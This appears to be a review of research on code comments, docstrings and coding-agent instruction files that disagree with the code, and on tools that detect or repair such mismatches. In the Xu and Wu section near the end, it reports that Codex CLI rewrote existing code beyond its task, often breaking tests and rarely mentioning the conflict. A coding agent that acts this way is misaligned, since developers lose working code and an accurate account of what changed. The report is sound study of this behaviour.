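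The last row shows the most surprising result. The models detected bugs in 55 methods on average when they had only the signature and the surrounding class, compared with 45 when they could read the buggy code. Names and context evidently gave them a fair idea of what a method should do, and seeing the faulty code partly overrode it. But guessing from context also produced many useless tests. Only 57% passed on either version, compared with 81% when the models had the docstring.

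Zhao and colleagues also tried a more careful docstring. Before writing it, the model had to look for logical mistakes and missing checks, and then describe the method as it would work once someone had corrected them. Two people read all 318 of these docstrings from each of two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Coder-Plus, and sorted them by whether they repeated the bug. The models then wrote tests from the docstrings without seeing the code. The percentages are shares of the methods in each group, calculated from the counts:

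| Docstring | Model | Methods | With a misguided test | With an effective test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| repeats the bug | Gemini | 48 | 50% | 13% |
| repeats the bug | Qwen | 66 | 35% | 21% |
| neither repeats nor corrects it | Gemini | 72 | 8% | 19% |
| neither repeats nor corrects it | Qwen | 101 | 6% | 17% |
| describes the correct behaviour | Gemini | 198 | 7% | 40% |
| describes the correct behaviour | Qwen | 151 | 7% | 36% |

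Both models were far more likely to accept a bug when the docstring repeated it. A correct docstring helped mainly with finding the bug, since one that didn't mention the buggy behavior led to about as few misguided tests. Some of this pattern may come from the bugs themselves, because an obvious mistake is easier both to correct in a docstring and to catch with a test. Zhao and colleagues didn't assign good and bad docstrings to the same methods, so the table can't separate the effect of the docstring from the effect of the bug.

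In one example, a small difference in a docstring's wording changed the tests the model wrote. A method puts text into a web page and should first escape it, which means replacing characters that a browser would read as code. The buggy version skips this step. The basic docstring describes the text as something that "should" already be escaped, which turns the bug into a requirement for the caller. With this docstring, the model wrote three misguided tests and no effective ones. The more careful docstring makes escaping the method's own job, and with it the model wrote five effective tests and no misguided ones.

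### Comments for models that repair code

A model that repairs code also needs to know what the programmer intended. Vitale, Scalabrino and Guglielmi (2026), in *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing*, give the example of a function that sorts a list of words. The function is correct if the sort is meant to be case-sensitive and has a bug otherwise, and a model can learn which was intended only from the documentation.

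They collected Java methods that programmers had fixed on GitHub. For each one, GPT-3.5 read the *fixed* version and wrote five short comments, covering what the method does, why it exists, how it works, how to use it and what properties it has. Vitale and colleagues trained two small models, CodeT5+ with 220 million parameters and DeepSeek-Coder with 1.3 billion, to turn buggy methods into fixed ones. They trained each model once with these comments and once without. The scores are the percentages of repairs that match the programmer's fix exactly:

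| Model | Training | No comments in the test | Comments from the fixed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ | without comments | 3.26% | 3.73% |
| CodeT5+ | with comments | 2.78% | 9.80% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | without comments | 5.57% | 7.90% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | with comments | 5.09% | 12.77% |

The scores are low partly because a valid repair counts as a failure if its wording differs from the original. GPT-4.1, which had no special training for the task, improved from 6.11% to 8.63% with the comments.

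These gains are close to a best case, since the comments come from the answer. Vitale and colleagues therefore repeated the test with comments that GPT-3.5 had written from the *buggy* code, and the benefit disappeared. The CodeT5+ model trained with comments scored 2.67%, compared with 2.78% when it had no comments. The one trained without comments fell from 3.26% to 2.92%. DeepSeek-Coder's results were similar.

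This fits the odds model, because a comment derived from the code adds no independent evidence. Those two drops were small, amounting to about 13 and 40 fewer exact repairs on a test set of 11,637 methods. The evidence that such comments are useless is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they are misleading.

In one case, Vitale and colleagues traced a failure to a comment. The method saves a user's answer and sends an event to report it. The correct repair was to stop storing the answer's ID number in the event, but the model stored the whole answer there instead. The comment explaining how the method works ended with a phrase about catching exceptions "to set in the event". When the researchers deleted that phrase, the model repaired the method correctly. The phrase was accurate, because the method does record exceptions in the event. Apparently, a comment can mislead a model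 just by mentioning the wrong operation near the bug.

When Vitale and colleagues analyzed the trained models, comments about how a method works got the most weight, but programmers also have to update those comments most often. After the researchers removed these comments from both training and testing, CodeT5+ still made 91% more exact repairs than it did without any comments.

### When the code overrules the text

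The code is most likely to overrule a false comment when a model works through it step by step and the question is only what the code returns. The same habit is a disadvantage when the code is wrong. Zhao and colleagues' results for the two models that they ran both with and without reasoning show this well:

| Model | Misguided tests from buggy code | Effective tests from buggy code | Effective tests from fixed code |
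|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, no reasoning | 149 | 88 | 361 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, reasoning | 187 | 88 | 372 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no reasoning | 114 | 140 | 279 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 155 | 99 | 293 |

Claude and Gemini both wrote more tests when they reasoned, but the share of misguided tests also rose, from 3.6% to 4.1% for Claude and from 3.2% to 3.9% for Gemini. Reasoning probably made them better at working out what the code does, including its bugs, but no more likely to check whether the code is right. Across all the models, those that wrote the most effective tests from fixed code also tended to write the most misguided tests from buggy code (a correlation of 0.90).

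Zhao and colleagues told models to look for bugs and then write tests as if those bugs were fixed. With the code still in the prompt, the models averaged 174 misguided tests and 138 effective ones. When the models put the results of the same analysis into a docstring and wrote the tests from that docstring alone, they averaged 87 misguided tests and 230 effective ones. So reasoning about the programmer's intention helped mostly when the model could no longer see the code that contradicted its conclusion.

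This approach relies entirely on the docstring, which is risky if the model has misjudged what the code is meant to do. The share of tests whose expected result matched neither version rose from 16% to 18%. Zhao and colleagues report that, for methods without a bug, tests written from a docstring raised false alarms 39% of the time, compared with 37% for tests written from the code.

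## How often documentation and code disagree, and how well the mismatch is found

In most of these experiments, researchers wrote the false comments and docstrings. Programmers also accidentally leave documentation that disagrees with the code in real projects. The best available count suggests that about one in nine documented functions has such a mismatch.

### Counting mismatches in real projects

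Xu, Wahab and colleagues (*DocPrism*, 2026) ran the DocPrism detector on 1,991 documented functions from 20 popular open-source projects in Python, TypeScript, C++ and Java. It flagged 337, which the researchers checked by hand. They confirmed that the documentation or the code was wrong in 211, or 11% of all the functions tested. This rate ranged from 8% in C++ to 12% in Python.

This is a lower bound, because nobody checked the functions the detector didn't flag. The researchers also labelled 52 other Python functions before running the detector on them. The scores they report imply that six of these (12%) had a real mismatch, so the detector probably isn't missing most mismatches. But a sample that small is compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 23%.

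The 211 functions contained 352 errors. In 47% of these, the documentation described behaviour that conflicted with the code's, and in 30% it described a feature that the code lacked. Most of the rest involved parameters or return types. In only 4% did the documentation and the code use different names for the same thing.

One of the errors comes from pandas, a popular Python library for data analysis (docstring shortened):

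```python
def set_test_mode(v: bool = True) -> None:
    """Keep track of whether numexpr was used, storing
    a True for each successful use."""
    global _TEST_MODE, _TEST_RESULT
    _TEST_MODE = v
    _TEST_RESULT = []
```

The function switches a mode on or off and empties a list. It doesn't store anything when numexpr, another library, is used. The name describes the body well and the docstring doesn't, so this is a name–docstring conflict that nobody set up as a test. The conflict is mild because some other function presumably fills the list, in which case the docstring explains what the test mode is for but is in the wrong place.

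Missing documentation is far more common than wrong documentation. In *ReCUBE*, more than half of the files that models have to reconstruct lack documentation, and another 27.5% have only one-line descriptions. Eghbali, Liu and Pradel (2026), in *Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence*, found docstrings on 47% of 238 functions from 12 Python projects. If 11% of those docstrings conflict with the code, about 5% of all functions have a mismatched docstring and 53% have none. This estimate is rough because the 47% and 11% figures come from different projects, but it suggests that a model reading real code has to rely on the name alone about ten times as often as it encounters a conflicting docstring.

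Benchmarks contain accidental mismatches too. One task in BigCodeBench asks for a function with parameters named `data` and `target`, but its description calls them "Data" and "Destination". In *Guidelines to Prompt Large Language Models for Code Generation*, Midolo, Tufano and colleagues (2026) collected tasks that a model had failed ten times out of ten. They showed the model its test failures until it produced working code, then had it rewrite the prompt. For this task, GPT-4o mini changed "Destination" to "target", and the code generated from the new prompt passed the tests.

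Rewrites made names consistent in only 3% of 627 repaired prompts, whereas they added details about the algorithm in 57%. The study covered only prompts that the models first failed and then repaired, so the 3% doesn't estimate how often benchmarks use inconsistent names. A rewrite could also change several things, so the inconsistent name may not have caused the failure.

### How DocPrism works

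Xu and colleagues found that language models flag too many functions when shown each one with its documentation and asked what is inconsistent. With ordinary prompts, Llama 3.1 70B flagged 90 to 97% of the functions, and GPT-4.1 did little better. A major reason is that documentation is normally shorter than code, and the models reported the details it left out. Larbi and colleagues had earlier found that models were similarly poor at picking out faulty task descriptions.

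Xu and colleagues therefore distinguish three kinds of inconsistency. Here are three docstrings for a function whose body is `return x + y`:

| Docstring | Kind of inconsistency |
|---|---|
| "Return the sum of x and y and save it to a file." | over-promise (the code lacks something) |
| "Return the product of x and y." | direct mismatch (the code does something else) |
| "Return a number calculated from x and y." | under-promise (the text leaves something out) |

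Over-promises and direct mismatches mean that either the text or the code is wrong. An under-promise is usually harmless, so DocPrism tries to leave it out of the report. It gives Llama a form to fill in, in this order:

1. Summarise the documentation.
2. Summarise the code.
3. Does the documentation describe anything that the code doesn't do? If so, copy the relevant lines and explain.
4. Does the code correctly implement the documentation? If not, copy the relevant lines and explain.
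5. Does the code do anything that the documentation doesn't mention? If so, copy the relevant lines and explain.

An ordinary program then deletes the answers to step 5 and highlights the other conflicts for the programmer. So the model is free to report omissions, and the program throws them away. Xu and colleagues compared this with simpler methods on the 52 functions they had labelled in advance:

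| Method | Functions flagged | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| plain request for inconsistencies | 94% | 12% |
| definitions of the three kinds, plus an instruction to omit under-promises | 98% | 12% |
| model labels each inconsistency, program deletes the under-promises | 48% | 20% |
| DocPrism | 14% | 71% |

Telling the model to leave out the under-promises had no effect on the number of flags. Having a program delete them worked better, but the model had labelled some of them as direct mismatches, and those stayed in. DocPrism asks about each kind separately, right where the answer goes, so the model doesn't have to remember the definitions. It apparently caught five of the six real mismatches. (The paper gives this share as 0.71, but its accuracy and F1 score only fit 0.83.)

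DocPrism flagged 17% of the 1,991 functions, and 63% of those flags were correct. Nearly half of the false alarms came from misreading the text or the code. Another 35% occurred because the model lacked information about what some other function did. For instance, a function in the Requests library has a docstring about printing "bug information" and gets that information by calling `info()`. DocPrism flagged it because nothing in the function itself shows what `info()` returns.

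### Detectors that read the edit

Several other detectors look at a change to the code and judge whether the existing comment still fits. They need many labelled examples, which usually come from JITDATA, a dataset of 40,688 edits from 1,518 Java projects. Its creators labelled the edits automatically. They assumed that the old comment was wrong for the new code if the programmer had changed the method and its comment together, and still right if the programmer had changed only the code.

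*CCISOLVER* (Zhong, Huo and colleagues, 2025) reports a check of 600 comments labelled as wrong in the JITDATA dataset, of which 274 (45.67%) weren't wrong. In most of these cases the programmer had only added or removed detail, for example by no longer mentioning that a method finds an account by its primary key. The dataset also labels comments as consistent when programmers forgot to update them, although these are mismatches that a detector should find.

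A detector can score well on such data and be useless on real code. C4RLLaMA, a language model trained on JITDATA, flagged all 500 of Xu and colleagues' Java functions as inconsistent. In samples Xu and colleagues checked by hand, 83% of its flags were correct on JITDATA but only 8% on the real functions. DocPrism's precision fell less, from 78% to 58%. JITDATA's inconsistent examples pair an old comment with new code, a combination that never existed in the project.

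Zhong and colleagues built CCIBENCH, a set of 22,360 examples, by filtering JITDATA with rules that catch trivial edits and a vote among three large models. Their system, CCISolver, uses a small, fast model to find outdated comments and a 14-billion-parameter model to rewrite them. The small model had an F1 score of 89.5 on CCIBENCH, compared with 82.8 for GPT-4o. Two of the researchers reviewed 150 of the rewritten comments and judged 65% correct.

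Nguyen, Bui and Nguyen (2025), in *Larger Is Not Always Better*, raised the F1 score to 93.4 with CARL-CCI, a model with only 220 million parameters. CCISolver reads an edit as one sequence, with tags that mark each piece as added, deleted, replaced or kept. CARL-CCI also receives the removed code and the new code as two separate lists. In one example, an edit changes a method's parameter type from `HttpServletRequest` to `AtmosphereRequest`, but the comment still mentions the old type. With separate lists, the model can detect that the type in the comment matches only the removed code. Training also makes the internal representations of an edit and its comment more similar when the two match and less similar when they don't.

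These scores probably overstate how well the detectors would work in practice. The vote removed examples that the large models didn't recognise as mismatches, which are likely to be the hard ones. Half of the test examples are also inconsistent, a far higher share than in real code. If a detector catches a share r of the mismatches and wrongly flags a share f of the good comments, and a share p of all comments are wrong, then

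$$\text{precision}=\frac{r\,p}{r\,p+f\,(1-p)}$$

CCISolver's results imply that it flags about 89% of outdated comments and wrongly flags about 10% of accurate ones. In the test, where half the comments were outdated, 90% of its flags were correct. If 11% were outdated, the rate that Xu and colleagues found, only about 52% of its flags would be correct. The share of comments that are outdated right after an edit may differ from 11%, but it's unlikely to be close to half.

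CARL-CCI also assumes that the comment was correct before the edit. It is therefore not designed to find a docstring that was wrong from the start, such as one that a programmer copied from another function and forgot to change.

### Finding names that don't fit their use

Identifiers can be wrong even in code without any comments. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *WitheredLeaf*, looked for places where a programmer had used a valid name but the wrong one. Their main example is a function that prepares the parts of a web address (shortened):

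```python
path_quoted   = quote(path)
params_quoted = quote(query)
query_quoted  = quote_plus(query)
```

The second line should use `params`. Python runs it without complaint, and the mistake stayed in a public project for about seven years.

WitheredLeaf relies on the right name being easy to predict from the surrounding code. It hides each name in turn and has CodeBERT predict it. If the prediction differs from the actual name, Code Llama, a larger model, predicts it too. GPT-4 then examines only the places where both predictions differ from the actual name. This saves money and improves accuracy. GPT-4 alone had a precision of less than 1% because it flagged harmless code, while the full system reached 23.57% and found 62.1% of the errors.

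Chen and colleagues ran WitheredLeaf on 154 popular Python and C projects and found 123 new flaws. They sent developers 69 fixes, 27 of which had been accepted by the time of the paper. The flaws are places where code uses the wrong name. WitheredLeaf isn't designed to find functions whose own names are wrong, such as one named `product_plus_2` that returns a sum. One could probably look for such functions by having a model predict a name from the body, as Gao and colleagues did, and comparing it with the real name.

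### Rewriting a docstring until it reproduces the code

A docstring can be accurate but too vague for a model to work from. In the html2text project, the docstring for the function `soft_br` is just "Soft breaks". The body calls `pbr` and sets the variable `br_toggle` to two spaces. A reader couldn't guess either step from the docstring.

Eghbali and colleagues propose a stricter standard. They call a docstring *equivalent* to a function's code if a given language model can write that code again from the docstring, the signature and the rest of the file. Their tool, Documentary, works towards this in a loop:

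1. The model writes a new body from the current docstring, without seeing the original body.
2. The same model compares the new body with the original. If it judges that they behave the same, Documentary stops and keeps the docstring.
3. Otherwise, the model lists the differences, finds the words in the docstring that caused them, and corrects those words or adds what is missing.

The loop runs up to five times, and the docstring can't have more lines than the function. If there is still no match, the model removes anything in the docstring that the code doesn't do and tries once more.

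For `soft_br`, the model's first attempt checked whether the text was inside a quotation and then printed a line break. The original does neither directly. The revised docstring explained the call to `pbr` and the two spaces, and on the next attempt the model wrote a matching body.

Eghbali and colleagues then ran each project's own tests on code that GPT-4.1 nano had written from the docstrings. The code behaved like the original for 127 of the 238 functions (53.4%), compared with 81 (34.0%) when the model had written the docstring in one go. It's less clear how reliable Documentary's reports of success are, because the paper gives the share confirmed by the tests as 66.4% in one place and 88.9% in another.

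The new docstrings also helped when the model had to predict a test's expected values and was given the signature, the docstring and the test, but not the code. GPT-4.1 nano correctly filled in 58.3% of 480 expected values with the original docstrings, 70.2% with docstrings written in one go, and 74.2% with Documentary's. Most of the improvement came from having a generated docstring at all, and the loop added four points. Eleven people who edited code using these docstrings found them more useful than the originals but weren't any faster.

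A docstring can pass this check and still contain a false statement. One of Documentary's docstrings describes a function that reads a list of websites allowed to contact a server. If there is no list, the function uses an empty one, which, according to the docstring, allows all websites. That's probably wrong, because an empty list of permitted sites normally permits none. But this claim doesn't affect the code a model writes from the docstring, so the comparison wouldn't catch it.

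The check also can't separate the docstring's effect from the name's. If a function is called `add` and returns `x + y`, an empty docstring would count as equivalent, because the model can write the body from the name alone.

### Rewriting an ambiguous task

Documentary needs finished code. SpecFix, which Jia, Morris and colleagues (2025) present in *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements*, works on a task description before anyone has written the code. It samples 20 programs from a model, runs them all on the same inputs, and groups the programs that give the same outputs. If a group makes up a share $p_i$ of the programs and passes a share $e_i$ of the examples in the description, SpecFix calculates

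$$\text{semantic entropy}=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i,\qquad \text{example consistency}=\sum_i p_i\,e_i$$

Entropy is zero when all the programs behave the same, and consistency is 1 when they all pass the examples. If both are true, SpecFix does not change the description.

Suppose the `product_plus_2` prompt includes an example in which 3 and 4 give 7, and 14 of the 20 programs return the product plus two while 6 return the sum (invented numbers). With natural logarithms, the entropy is about 0.61, and the consistency is 0.3. SpecFix selects the largest group that passes every example. Here that group returns the sum, even though most programs follow the name. SpecFix then shows the model both kinds of program and prompts it to make the smallest change to the description that allows the sum and rules out the product plus two. If no group passes the examples, SpecFix first has the model repair a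 program from the largest group. It samples again after each rewrite, for up to three rounds.

One of Jia and colleagues' tasks is to delete "repeating" connections from a network. All 20 programs from DeepSeek-V3 kept the first copy of each repeated connection, although the example showed that every copy should be deleted. After SpecFix added a sentence saying to keep only connections that appear exactly once, DeepSeek-V3 got the task right every time.

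Jia and colleagues tested SpecFix on HumanEval+ and MBPP+. For comparison, they also simply asked each model to find and fix ambiguous descriptions. These are the pass@1 scores:

| Model | Benchmark | Original | Asked to fix it | SpecFix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | HumanEval+ | 87.8% | 84.8% | 92.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | MBPP+ | 79.4% | 79.1% | 82.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | HumanEval+ | 84.4% | 83.3% | 87.7% |
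| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | MBPP+ | 79.2% | 76.1% | 82.3% |
| GPT-4o | HumanEval+ | 82.0% | 80.1% | 87.6% |
| GPT-4o | MBPP+ | 78.2% | 76.0% | 80.6% |

Asking the models directly lowered the scores in all six cases, while SpecFix raised them by an average of 3.6 points. The paper's abstract gives an absolute gain of 4.3%, but that figure is relative to the original scores. SpecFix changed about 24% of the descriptions, and the average pass@1 on those rose from 46% to 61%.

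SpecFix sometimes chooses the wrong interpretation of a task. In four of the six cases, the share of tasks a model solved at least once in ten attempts fell slightly, even though pass@1 rose. For GPT-4o on MBPP+, it fell from 84.9% to 82.7%. Some rewrites also seem to suit one model rather than make the task clearer. Descriptions repaired by one model usually helped the other two, but lowered the score in 3 of 12 comparisons.

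SpecFix's improvement comes mostly from the examples. With GPT-4o on HumanEval+, SpecFix improved pass@1 by 0.9% when it only reduced entropy, by 4.2% when it only increased example consistency, and by 6.8% when it did both. Without an example, SpecFix favours the most common behaviour, which in the invented case above would mean rewriting a correct docstring to match a misleading name.

### Whether to correct the text or the code

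Finding a mismatch doesn't show which side is wrong. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with `getRootCollectionsCount` from Hoppscotch, a TypeScript project. According to its documentation, the function returns the number of top-level collections, which is the highest order index plus 1. The code returns the highest index without adding 1.

Suppose there are three collections. If their indexes are 0, 1 and 2, the code returns 2 and has a bug. If they are 1, 2 and 3, the code correctly returns 3, and the "plus 1" in the documentation is the mistake. The function's name fits the intended result in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the code or the documentation is wrong. A programmer has to look elsewhere in the project to find out where the numbering starts.

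CCISolver and Documentary always change the text, without determining whether the text or the code is wrong. That works when somebody has forgotten to update a comment, but if the code has a bug, a successful repair produces a docstring that accurately describes the bug. Zhao and colleagues found that models were much more likely to write tests that accept a bug when the docstring repeated it. Edit history helps only partly, because it shows whether the text or the code changed last but not whether that change was right. Outdated instruction files for coding agents present the same uncertainty. DocPrism corrects neither the text nor the code and leaves the decision to the programmer.

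## Coding agents working from outdated instructions and documentation

Most of the experiments so far gave a model everything it needed in one prompt. A coding agent is a language model that opens files, edits them and runs commands until it has finished a programming task. It starts each session with no memory of the project, so developers write an instruction file for it, usually named `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`. The file explains how to build and test the project, where its parts are and which conventions its code follows. Here are two lines of the kind that such files contain, both from studies described below:

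```text
- Run the tests with: pytest tests/ifds
- Use print() for progress messages.
```

Both lines can go out of date. If somebody moves the tests to another folder, the `pytest` command stops working. If the team switches from `print` to Python's logging tools, new code that uses `print` still runs but no longer matches the rest of the project.

### How the file reaches the model

*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) describes how two popular agents give instruction files to the model. Anthropic's Claude Code puts `CLAUDE.md` in a user message directly after the system prompt, which holds the agent developer's own instructions. It adds an emphatic preamble stating that the file overrides the model's default behaviour. OpenAI's Codex CLI puts `AGENTS.md` in the same kind of message, without the emphatic preamble. Both agents place a user's personal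 instruction file, which applies to all of their projects, before the project's file.

The model sees the code later, only when the agent opens a file and a tool returns its contents. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), which examined the source code of eleven agents, Gemini CLI and Hermes also load instruction files from subfolders by adding them to tool output.

### How often instruction files are out of date

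Many developers write an instruction file once and don't update it. Xu and Wu, citing *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026), report that developers never modified 73.8% of the AI configuration files in 441 company repositories. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) found that 58% of 6,145 files had only one commit (one saved change). But these files had a median age of four months, so many of them may not have needed a change yet. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) found 24 single-commit files among about 100, and work had continued on all 24 projects after developers added the file.

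An instruction file that nobody has edited can still be correct. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, searched for errors directly by checking whether the functions, files and other code elements that an instruction file mentions had disappeared since developers first added the file. At least one had disappeared in 23.0% of 356 repositories, but only 230 of 18,048 references (1.3%) were affected. One of the researchers inspected 50 of the affected references by hand and found that only 32 were clearly real errors. The method also misses errors in lines that developers added later.

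In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) checked 41,090 mentions of files and folders in 3,602 instruction files. They estimate that 2.2% were real errors, compared with 3.5% in the same projects' README files, which people write for other people. When a change to the code made a path wrong, developers fixed the instruction file 61% of the time, usually in the same commit. The average instruction file mentions about 11 paths, so if errors were spread evenly, roughly one file in five would contain an error.

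These counts cover only paths and names, which a script can look up, so they don't measure how often a convention such as the `print` rule is out of date. The closest evidence is Ghimire and Damian's check of 184 rules about which parts of a program may import which others. The code already broke 33 of these rules (18%) on the day developers wrote them, and nearly all 33 stayed broken. Most of the offending code was older than the rule it broke. Ghimire and Damian conclude that such rules often describe the architecture a team wants rather than the one it has. In those projects, the file reflects the team's current intentions better than the code does.

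Outdated instructions also occur in large, active projects. For 13 days after developers moved the Supabase dashboard to version 19 of the React library, an instruction file still instructed agents to avoid React 19 patterns. For 24 days, an `AGENTS.md` file in Codex CLI's own repository required agents to update a document that somebody had already deleted.

### Written standards against existing code

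Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, tested what agents do when a written standard contradicts the code around it. The standard had ten rules, and the existing code broke either four or all ten. For instance, the standard required whole cents for amounts of money, while the code used floating-point numbers. In all 39 trials, the agents followed the standard on every decision where the two conflicted.

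The agents might simply have preferred good practice, so Mohammadi and colleagues also reversed the conflict. The standard now required the worse practice and the code showed the better one. The agents still followed the standard, even when that meant using floating-point numbers for money. A further comparison, with ten trials per condition, measured how often agents chose the better practice:

| What the agent had | Decisions made the better way |
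|---|---|
| a standard that agreed with the good code | 100% |
| good code and no standard | 33% |
| good code and a standard requiring the worse practice | 0% |

An outdated standard was therefore worse than none. It's a little surprising that good code alone had such a weak effect, because Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Precedent or Intent?* that agents almost always copy existing code. They asked four agents to add a feature to a small web application. Each task left one choice open, such as whether to return an ID as a number or as text. With no examples to copy, all four agents made the same default choices. When the existing code consistently did the opposite, the agents followed it in 359 of 360 trials.

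One possible explanation is that Zhu and colleagues' task description, unlike the other study's, told agents to follow the conventions of the existing code. Agents also tended to copy nearby files. When three files for the feature's own part of the application used the less usual option and three files for a similar part didn't, agents copied the nearby files in 96% of trials. When the two sets were swapped, agents copied the more distant files in only 4%.

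### Xu and Wu's experiment

Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects, each with three to eight modules, a passing test suite, an instruction file and a request for a new feature. To write the feature, an agent had to make four or five choices between two conventions, such as `print` or logging. The code consistently used one convention, and the instruction file specified the other. For each of the 16 kinds of choice, the two conventions were swapped in some projects, so an agent's preference for one convention couldn't favour the file or the code overall.

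Xu and Wu gave these projects to Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, and to Codex CLI, running GPT-6 Sol. Each agent worked on every project twice with an extra sentence in the user's personal instruction file and twice without it, for a total of 320 runs. The extra sentence was an instruction to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when documentation and code disagree, and to list every inconsistency in the final reply.

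| Result | Claude Code, no sentence | Claude Code, sentence | Codex CLI, no sentence | Codex CLI, sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| choices that match the code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| runs that reported the conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| runs that rewrote existing code | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| runs that passed all the tests | 100% | 100% | 78.8% | 100% |

Without the sentence, 90.1% of the two agents' choices matched the file and 4.2% matched the code. Both agents usually followed the file on 14 of the 16 kinds of choice. The exceptions were money and configuration, where Claude Code followed the file less than half the time. Adding the sentence raised agreement with the code to 91.4%.

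In one reply, Claude Code listed four existing modules that "go against CLAUDE.md", so it had noticed the conflict and treated the code as wrong. Codex CLI usually followed the file without comment, but in 20 runs it also rewrote existing code to match, removing a median of 198 lines. The project's own tests failed after 17 of these rewrites. In one project, Codex CLI replaced named constants with plain strings, so the original tests could no longer import the constants.

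As with `product_plus_2`, it's debatable whether following the file is a mistake. Xu and Wu stipulate that the file is outdated, but the same mismatch would appear if a team had just decided to switch conventions and hadn't yet changed its old code. Claude Code followed the file and reported the conflict, which would suit such a team well. Codex CLI's rewrites are harder to defend because they broke working code and the agent rarely mentioned the conflict.

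For the same reason, the extra sentence could backfire. Ghimire and Damian give the example of a rule not to import a library called `moment` because the team is replacing it. An agent that always follows the existing code might keep importing `moment`, since the old code does. Xu and Wu tested only projects in which the agent was supposed to follow the code. Their sentence also combines two instructions, to follow the code and to report conflicts, so the results don't show whether the agents would have reported the conflicts without the second instruction.

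### Does the file win because instructions outrank tool output?

Xu and Wu attribute the results to how developers train models to follow system and user messages over text that a tool returns. This training protects against prompt injection, in which a web page or file contains text meant to hijack the agent. On this explanation, agents follow the `print` rule over the logging code because the rule arrives in a user message and the code arrives as tool output. Xu and Wu correctly predicted that agents would follow the rule even after noticing the conflict, and that an instruction favouring the code would reverse the outcome.

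Both would also hold if rank made no difference. Agents may prefer the explicit rules in an instruction file to the examples in existing code, wherever each appears. A direct order to follow the code should work under either explanation. Claude Code's emphatic preamble, at least, isn't needed for an agent to follow the file, because Codex CLI has no such preamble and followed the file even more often.

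Another experiment by Zhu and colleagues helps to separate rank from wording. All the existing code used one option, and the task description called for the other. In one condition it contained a written rule that took precedence over existing code, and in another it contained only a snippet of code showing the wanted option. The table gives the number of successful trials out of 15:

| Agent and choice | No guidance | Written rule | Code snippet |
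|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, format of IDs | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Sol, format of IDs | 0 | 14 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, layout of responses | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Sol, layout of responses | 0 | 15 | 15 |

The rule and the snippet both came from the user, and the code that contradicted them was tool output, which ranks lower. Sonnet still ignored the snippet in all 15 trials on the format of IDs and copied the existing code, so rank alone didn't decide the outcome. The rule differed from the snippet both in being a rule and in stating its priority, so the experiment doesn't show which of these made it effective.

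Mohammadi and colleagues' result also fits the ranking explanation poorly. Their standard was an ordinary project file, `STYLE.md`, which the agents presumably opened with the same tool as the code, yet they followed it every time there was a conflict. This is fairly weak evidence against the explanation, because the tasks apparently told agents to reread the standard, which may have given it the authority of a user instruction. Mohammadi and colleagues leave open whether authority, wording or reading order was responsible.

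*Harness-IF* (2026) placed rules in different parts of an agent's input, and Xu and Wu also cite it as evidence that agents follow project files over tool descriptions. But a tool description tells the agent how to use a tool and isn't the tool's output. A better test would put the same outdated rule in a user message in some runs and in tool output in others. Agents such as Gemini CLI, which load some instruction files each way, would make this fairly easy. Until someone runs this test, rank is a plausible part of the explanation, but the preference for explicit rules explains the results at least as well.

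Neither explanation predicts whether a model will follow a function's name or its docstring when the two conflict. They normally appear in the same prompt or source file, so they have equal rank. A preference for explicit statements might slightly favour the docstring, since it's a full sentence. But the name `product_plus_2` also specifies a calculation quite explicitly, unlike a module that just happens to use logging.

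Coding agents also follow written rules in real projects. Zhu and colleagues put a rule about the layout of responses in the instruction files of four open-source projects whose existing code contradicted it. The agents followed the rule and passed the tests in 117 of 120 trials, compared with none of 120 without the rule.

### Commands and paths that no longer work

Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, studied three outdated lines from real projects. The first is the `pytest` command shown earlier, from the pyflow project, whose developers had moved the tests. The second gives the old location of a piece of code. The third is a step in a procedure for adding a component and names a folder that no longer exists.

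They planted bugs in the three projects and asked Claude Code to fix them, using Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. There were 22 tasks and 732 runs. Each task had one version with the outdated line, one with a corrected line and one with no line at all. The table shows how many runs used the old path:

| Line | Outdated | Deleted | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| test command | 78 of 80 | 1 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
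| code location | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |
| step in a procedure | 55 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |

The agents fixed the bug in 242 of 244 runs with an outdated line and 240 of 244 with a corrected one, so someone who looked only at the finished code would have seen no harm from the outdated line.

Whether an agent used an outdated line depended mostly on the task. Every fix in pyflow ended with running the tests, so nearly every run used the bad command. No task required the code at the outdated location, and no agent looked for it. Whether agents followed the outdated procedure depended on the bug report. When the report described the problem vaguely, 39 of 40 runs used the old folder, compared with 16 of 40 when it named the faulty function.

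With the bad test command, `pytest` found no tests and returned an error. The error was easy to miss because the agents usually passed the output through `tail`, a command that shows only the last few lines, and the system reported that `tail` had succeeded. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, the first check of the repaired code ran no tests.

The agents usually recovered within a few steps by searching the project. Sonnet averaged 7.8 tool calls with the outdated test command and 5.8 with the corrected one. Mehtiyev and colleagues couldn't detect any extra work for Haiku, or for either model with the other two lines. Haiku averaged fewer calls with the outdated test command than with the corrected one (16.0 against 18.2), but its runs varied too much for the difference to be meaningful.

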